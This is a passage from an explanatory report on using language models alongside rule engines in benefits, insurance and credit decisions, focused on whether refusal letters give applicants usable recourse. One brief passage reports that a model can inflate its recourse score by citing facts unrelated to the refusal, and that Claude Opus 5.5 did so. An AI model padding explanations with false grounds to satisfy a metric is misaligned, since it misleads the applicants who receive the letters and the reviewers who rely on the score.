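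The experiment also suggests that listing the required evidence makes a vague condition less vague. The catalogue listed what the notes had to contain for each service, such as the duration of a long consultation. When the researchers removed these lists, all four models became worse at recognising missing information. Gemma's score fell from 13 of 14 items to 7, and MedGemma's from 5 to 0. An insurer that wants a model to judge medical necessity should therefore write down what evidence it expects, which also gives the patient something specific to dispute.

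### Quotation, confirmation and abstention

When a model must quote its evidence, a reviewer knows where to look in the document, and software can check that the quoted words appear there. This check catches invented evidence but not a real sentence that the model misinterpreted, and in the billing system even a single matching letter could pass. Quotations also don't reveal relevant sentences that the model missed.

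Requiring quotations can also block correct answers. Across the hybrid runs with and without the lists of required evidence, the quotation check rejected 21 judgments, of which 19 were right. In one case, an examination had not taken place, according to the notes. Gemma correctly found that the notes contradicted the bill but supplied no quotation, so the system declared the case impossible to evaluate instead of rejecting the bill. That is safer than a wrong approval, but somebody then has to evaluate the case.

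Before deciding, a benefits agency can also send the applicant a short list of the extracted facts and ask for corrections. An applicant will probably notice if the list gives their income as 2,500 instead of 1,500, or leaves out a disabled child. If we assume for illustration that applicants would catch 80 percent of errors, the error rate per fact would fall from 3 to 0.6 percent. With eight independent facts, the share of cases with every fact right would rise from 78 to about 95 percent.

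Applicants have less reason to report an error in their favour, so the agency still needs its own checks. It also cannot treat silence as agreement, because some people will never see the list, as happened with Michigan's questionnaires.

Abstention means stopping without a decision when the evidence is inadequate. To do this, an engine needs a third value, "unknown", besides true and false. Suppose a household's income is within the limit, but the model cannot determine whether anyone is disabled. If savings are 2,000, the engine can approve the claim because the household qualifies either way. If savings are 4,000, eligibility depends on whether someone is disabled, so the engine should send the case to a caseworker. Yu's system returns "pending review" when evidence is missing.

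An agency can also send doubtful facts to staff, but they may have to review many cases. If the model marks 5 percent of facts as doubtful and each case has eight facts, about 34 percent of cases contain at least one doubtful fact. Checking only facts that could change the outcome reduces that number. The agency would also have to test whether the facts marked as doubtful are the ones the model gets wrong. Yu has a person review any rule that a model extracts from policy text with a confidence score below 0.7, but chose that threshold without testing it.

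### Who uses these designs

There is little public evidence that benefits agencies or insurers run a full hybrid, in which a language model supplies facts and a rule engine decides. Pokharel and colleagues used real plan documents from internal data but reported an evaluation rather than live use. Aethis has an immigration pilot, and Simpson and colleagues say the Aethis engine keeps every version of a rule and links each result to the legislation.

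The closest example in benefits is a pilot that Code for America (2026), a non-profit that works on government technology, announced with Anthropic. They are building Claude tools to help caseworkers answer policy questions, review eligibility documents and write to recipients. The document review could become an extraction design if its results went into a state's eligibility engine, but the announcement describes help for caseworkers rather than automated decisions.

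A misread income can cost both the household and the state money. StateScoop reported that H.R. 1, a 2025 federal law, requires states to share SNAP costs according to their payment error rates, and that rates above 6 percent bring corrective action and possible penalties.

### The case against hybrids

On current evidence, accuracy is not a general reason to choose a hybrid. Writing a program greatly improved accuracy on tax returns, but it made little difference in triage, helped only some models with medical bills and reduced accuracy on insurance plans. As models improve, some organisations will ask why they should pay for a second system that changes few decisions. The reason has to be that they need to inspect, explain or correct those decisions.

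Staff also have to update the rules when the law changes. The Digital Benefits Network's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) draws on interviews with leaders in seven states that were adapting their eligibility systems to major SNAP and Medicaid changes under H.R. 1. One state practitioner had earlier described updating old code as "a scramble", according to the Digital Benefits Network. If a language model decides directly, staff can replace the policy text in its prompt on the day a law changes, which is faster, but they still have to test whether the model applies the new text correctly. Models that draft code may also make rules easier to maintain, which weakens the maintenance objection to rule engines.

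A harder problem arises when the application of a standard changes but its wording does not. Bae also examined German rules that set a minimum number of certain procedures for each hospital. Hospitals below the threshold may still be entitled to perform the procedures, and insurers can refuse only if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of data, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that had permission rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program that encoded only the threshold would have missed this change. A language model could judge the doubts in each case, but its judgment would then decide many outcomes, and the fixed rules around it would add little oversight.

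Extraction can also involve discretion that nobody planned to give the model. Suppose an applicant earns 1,500 a month and writes that her sister sends her 400 "until I'm back on my feet". The model has to treat the 400 as income or as a loan. If it counts the 400 as income, it enters a total of 1,900, and the engine refuses the claim because the limit is 1,800. The refusal letter correctly reports the rule and the figure in the file. A tribunal that checks only the rules and the trace will find nothing wrong, because the model decided how to classify the 400 before the engine applied any rules.

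The agency can recover some of this discretion by having the model record the 400 and its source separately, and by writing a rule on whether family support counts. The trace would then show the choice, and the applicant could challenge it. But designers can do this only for choices they foresee, and they can't foresee every way people will describe their lives.

The model also reads details in the letter that the engine never receives. In the loan experiment, a sentence about religion changed one model's decision. A similar detail could influence whether a model treats a sister's help as a loan. The engine's trace would still look neutral, because its rules don't mention religion. To detect the influence, an agency would have to run the same kind of paired test on the extraction, comparing the facts the model enters from each version of the letter.

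## When a language model explains a rule engine's refusal

A family with net assets above $100,000 and a home it could live in applies for public housing in the United States. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, receives the rules, the application and the decision, and writes only that the family's assets exceed the limit. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again and is refused again because it owns the home.

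The family is invented, but the explanation is a real output from an experiment by Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. It is true and cites the right regulation. The rule engine made the decision, so the model did not have to explain its own behaviour, which is where faithfulness is most in doubt. The letter still failed the family because it left out an exception. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, lifts the ownership bar for a family that is offering the home for sale.

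Benefits agencies may soon use models this way. Code for America, for example, is building Claude tools meant to draft messages to recipients. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code Demos* describes a feature that uses a language model to explain the calculations of PolicyEngine, an open-source rules engine for taxes and benefits.

### Why one true reason can fail

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, could turn the refusal into an approval. Let x be the refused application, D the rule engine's decision and e the explanation. Let Δ be the facts that e cites, leaving out any that define the request itself. Then:

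RV(e) = 1 if some application y differs from x only in Δ and D(y) = approve; otherwise RV(e) = 0

The request stays fixed because a student refused a Pell grant, a federal grant for undergraduates, gains little from learning that a different aid programme would accept her.

Suppose a household with no disabled member applies for the invented benefit with an income of 2,000 and savings of 4,000. Its income is over the limit of 1,800, and its savings are over the limit of 3,000, which applies to every household without a disabled member.

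| Facts the explanation cites | What the household changes | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Income falls to 1,800 | Refused because of savings |
| Savings and no disabled member | Savings fall to 3,000 | Refused because of income |
| Income and savings | Both fall to the limit | Approved |

In this analysis, a reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. The household has two: its income, and the combination of its savings with the absence of a disabled member. If the reasons are R₁ to Rₖ, the test becomes:

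RV(e) = 1 if and only if Δ contains at least one fact from every reason R₁, ..., Rₖ

If the explanation cites none of the facts behind one of the reasons for a refusal, that reason still applies however the applicant changes the cited facts. If it cites at least one fact from every reason, the uncited facts alone don't guarantee a refusal, so some combination of changes to the cited facts will reverse it. Citing a single reason is therefore enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. The same is true of the either-or credit penalty that Shanklin and colleagues discuss.

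### Seven rule systems and 20 models

Arunkumar V encoded rules for three federal benefits: SNAP for a one-person household, public housing and student aid. Four other systems controlled access to documents, code and computing resources. Each of the seven systems used 5 to 10 facts, each with a few possible values, so a program could check every combination and compute every reason for each refusal.

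| Benefit | Refused combinations | Share with two or more reasons | Of those, share where no single reason is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 3,108 | 70 percent | 95 percent |
| Student aid | 3,428 | 95 percent | 99.8 percent |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 96 percent | 100 percent |

Three of the access systems gave similar results in the last column. In the fourth system, based on GitHub, every reason involved the user's role, so one correct reason was always enough.

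The experiment used 60 refusals from each system, half of which had several reasons. Twenty models received the policy, the application and the decision, and the standard prompt asked them to explain the refusal in two to four sentences for the audit log. Five answers per prompt and several versions of the prompt produced 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program computed whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. The author also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the verdict on recourse was the same for 95 percent of them.

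For refusals selected because they had several reasons, the five frontier models offered recourse in 92 to 99 percent of cases. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44 to 97 percent, and smaller ones in 23 to 70 percent. The percentages fell as the number of reasons rose. The table gives the average percentage of explanations that offered recourse.

| Reasons for the refusal | Smaller open models | Four open models with extra reasoning | Frontier models | Facts in the smallest successful change |
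|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59 | 97 | 99 | 1.9 |
| Three | 33 | 92 | 98 | 2.9 |
| Four or more | 12 | 76 | 84 | 4.5 |

When a refusal had four or more reasons, six of the nine models in the two reasoning groups scored below 80 percent. Only 34 refusals were this complex, so small differences between models mean little. Three frontier models that had each scored 76 percent were rerun on these cases with more reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 93 percent and GPT-6 Luna to 88, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78.

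A model can also raise its score by citing facts unrelated to the refusal, because the score depends only on whether the explanation includes the right facts. Claude Opus 5.5 gave recourse in 99 percent of cases, but about a fifth of the facts it cited were not part of any reason for the refusal and would be false grounds if they appeared in a letter.

### Checks that miss the second reason

An agency might check whether each generated letter names a rule that the application failed. Arunkumar V measured how well this check predicts whether an explanation gives recourse, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a check scores a random explanation that gives recourse above a random one that doesn't, counting ties as half. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

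For the smaller open models, the check scored 0.93 when a refusal had one reason. When a refusal had several reasons, it scored 0.78 for the GitHub rules, where the reasons share a fact, and between 0.50 and 0.57 for the other six systems. Of the explanations that cited at least one reason in full, 37 percent would still have left the applicant refused.

Language models asked to judge whether the stated reasons were correct could barely tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. Three judges rated 84 to 89 percent of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When the question was whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An agency would therefore need to test its judge on cases with known answers.

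A legal consistency check has the same limitation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, took explanations from published appeals over California food benefits and compared them with the state's rules using a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold together. If an explanation conflicts with the law, the solver identifies the clause. This helps because the notice is often the only justification an applicant sees. But the housing letter would pass, since assets above the limit do justify a refusal.

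### Correct decisions with incomplete justifications

Incomplete justifications are also common when the language model makes the decision. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models apply written rules to cases about policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions. In one example, two answers correctly reject a claim, but the first cites a missed deadline even though the claimant had a valid waiver. The second accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. A claimant who received the first answer would contest the deadline and still be refused for lack of coverage.

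A language model extracted the rules, conditions and evidence stated in each of more than 86,000 answers, and software compared them with a reference justification. On average, 40.2 percent of the correct decisions had an incomplete justification, and the share ranged from 24.8 to 76.7 percent across the models. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the automatic labels 87 percent of the time.

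This standard is stricter than recourse. If one failed condition settles a case, an answer that stops there is logically sound, but Zhao and colleagues count it as incomplete if the reference requires the other conditions too. The 40.2 percent therefore includes some valid arguments. An explanation can give recourse by naming just one fact from each reason, and 23 percent of the recourse-valid explanations in Arunkumar V's experiment were incomplete.

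Zhao and colleagues also tested 18 existing evaluators, 15 of them language models acting as judges. Among correct decisions, the best evaluator separated complete from incomplete justifications with an AUROC of 0.573, even though the judges had explicit instructions on what completeness required. A model trained for the task reached 0.692, but it caught only about a third of the incomplete justifications at the threshold the researchers used. An agency that screened its letters with such a judge would miss most of the incomplete justifications.

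### Prompts that help and prompts that don't

Adding one sentence that asked for every rule or missing permission behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent. The gains ranged from 14 to 61 percentage points. Frontier models gained at most 5 points, since most had little room to improve. Three small models also tried other prompts, with these percentages of explanations giving recourse on the refusals drawn for having several reasons:

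| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the refusal | 40 | 23 | 31 |
| Say exactly what would need to change | 34 | 25 | 29 |
| Name every rule | 79 | 84 | 55 |
| Include this smallest successful change | 90 | 79 | 58 |
| Explain each of these computed reasons | 98 | 99.7 | 87 |

Asking what the applicant should change made almost no difference to how useful the advice was. Asking for every rule worked much better, but made the explanations longer and less precise. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of cited facts that belonged to a real reason fell from 90 to 75 percent.

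Zhao and colleagues found that a similar instruction helped much less, reducing incomplete justifications by 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Much of the difference is probably due to their standard, which also covers the supporting rules and evidence and how the answer combines them.

The model also needs the actual rules, because it has to guess them if an agency sends only the outcome and the applicant's file. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, fell from 97 to 58 percent when it was given the application and decision but not the policy. On public housing, it fell from 100 to 15 percent.

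A recourse-valid explanation can name the right fact without giving a value that would lead to an approval. When the three small models explained what needed to change, 81 to 86 percent of their explanations proposed a usable change, but applying exactly those changes reversed only 17 to 21 percent of the refusals. These figures are less certain than the ones for recourse because another language model extracted the proposed changes from the text, and nobody checked that step by hand.

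### Combinations of facts and real applicants

Arunkumar V drew the refusals from all possible combinations of facts, not from agency records. So the experiment shows how explanations go wrong when an applicant fails several rules, but not how many real applicants do. If most people fail only one rule, most one-reason letters will be adequate.

The same method exaggerates how often nothing can be done. Three facts counted as unchangeable in the experiment's public-housing rules: immigration status, a conviction for making methamphetamine and lifetime registration as a sex offender. If each of these barred half of the combinations independently, seven in eight would contain at least one. That is close to the experiment's result, in which no change would help in 86 percent of the public-housing refusals with several reasons. The figure was 70 percent for student aid and 45 percent for SNAP.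 Very few families who apply for housing are likely to have either of the criminal bars, so the real share should be much lower.

Such cases still occur, and they need a different letter. An applicant who is permanently barred should learn that reducing their savings won't help. The experiment did not measure whether models tell people this. When the author counted only changes an applicant could make, frontier models gave recourse in 96 percent of student-aid refusals and 98 percent of public-housing refusals, but those figures come from only 13 and 7 refusals.

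Each encoded rule also simplifies the law by reducing complicated provisions to a few categories. The federal regulations themselves did not yet reflect recent changes to SNAP and student aid.

### Computing the reasons before writing the letter

Since the rules determine the reasons, the agency can compute them and leave the model only the wording:

1. The rule engine runs every rule, even after one has already refused the application.
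2. Software computes all the reasons and the smallest set of changes that would succeed, keeping fixed the benefit requested and any facts nobody can change.
3. The model writes the letter from that list.
4. Software checks the letter against the list and sends a fixed template if anything is missing.

For simple rules, the second step needs little more than a list of the rules the application failed. Rules with nested exceptions require a search, because changing one fact may remove a reason for refusal or create a new one. Ten yes-or-no facts give only 1,024 combinations to check, but larger systems would need a solver.

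The fourth step is necessary because models leave things out even when they have the full list. Llama-3.1-8B received every computed reason, and 13 percent of its explanations still gave no recourse. *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine models with rules by Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), includes several safeguards. The simplest is to require the letter to contain the decision word, but a search for "admitted" also accepts "not admitted". A stronger check uses a second model to extract the facts from the finished letter, so that software can compare them with the originals. In one hackathon project that Handschuh and colleagues describe, a second reader reduced the share of instructions with a changed meaning from 4.6 to 0.2 percent.

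The software can also prevent the model from writing figures. In another of their designs, the model writes the words before and after a gap, and the software inserts the amount. The software rejects any wording that contains a digit, so the model cannot put an invented limit next to the real one.

A similar system already exists for industrial faults. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), detectors identify the cause and a language model explains it to the operator. If the explanation fails any of six checks, the operator sees a template instead. The checks cover format and whether the explanation names the right cause, among other things, but people have to audit whether its meaning is faithful.

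A system with a reliable template may not need a language model to explain a refusal. Handschuh and colleagues prefer templates where the audience and wording are known, as they are for most refusal letters. A template takes almost no effort to run and never omits a failed rule. The model is more useful afterwards, when an applicant writes back to ask whether selling a car would be enough to qualify. The rule engine can test that change, and the model can put the answer into words.

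None of this is available if a language model made the decision, because there are no explicit rules from which to compute the reasons. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models proposed changes meant to reverse their own predictions, but no model on any dataset could reliably find ones that both worked and were as small as possible.

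The reasons a rule engine computes can still be false if the recorded facts are wrong, as when a model misreads a bank statement at intake. A letter that lists every reason gives the applicant a chance to notice the error. If the housing authority's records wrongly show that the family owns a home, a letter that mentions only the family's assets will not reveal the mistake. The letter should also include grounds nobody can change, such as age, because the applicant can still correct a wrong date of birth.

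### Regulation B and the fifth reason

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, however, advises American lenders that giving more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help the applicant. This makes sense for a scorecard, where one improvement can make up for several weaknesses.

Listing only four reasons works less well when a lender refuses anyone who fails any one of its conditions. An applicant who fails five unrelated conditions can fix the four listed in the notice and still be refused. In Arunkumar V's experiment, reversing a refusal with four or more reasons required changing at least 4.5 facts on average, so many of those applicants would have needed a longer list.

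The advice is not a legal limit, and other parts of the commentary support fuller disclosure. A lender that refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that specific factor. The commentary does not cover cases where five such factors apply, but a lender would find it hard to defend leaving out one that was enough for refusal by itself.

The concern behind the advice is still reasonable, because a long list can bury the most important point. Arunkumar V tested six language models as applicants, rather than human readers, and had them choose which facts to change. When the letter gave one reason, their choices addressed every ground for refusal in 1 to 4 percent of trials. When it gave all the reasons, they did so in 11 to 96 percent, depending on the model. Fuller letters helped every model, but some still missed grounds that the letter listed.

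A lender can keep a longer notice usable by first stating that the applicant failed five conditions and must meet all of them, then listing each in a few words. If the lender lists only four, it should at least add that fixing those will not be enough. Arunkumar V similarly recommends that benefits decisions at least name every reason or say that more than one applies. Arunkumar V accepts that full disclosure in computer security can help an intruder probe the rules, but considers the balance different for someone who may lose months of benefits by fixing one problem at a time.
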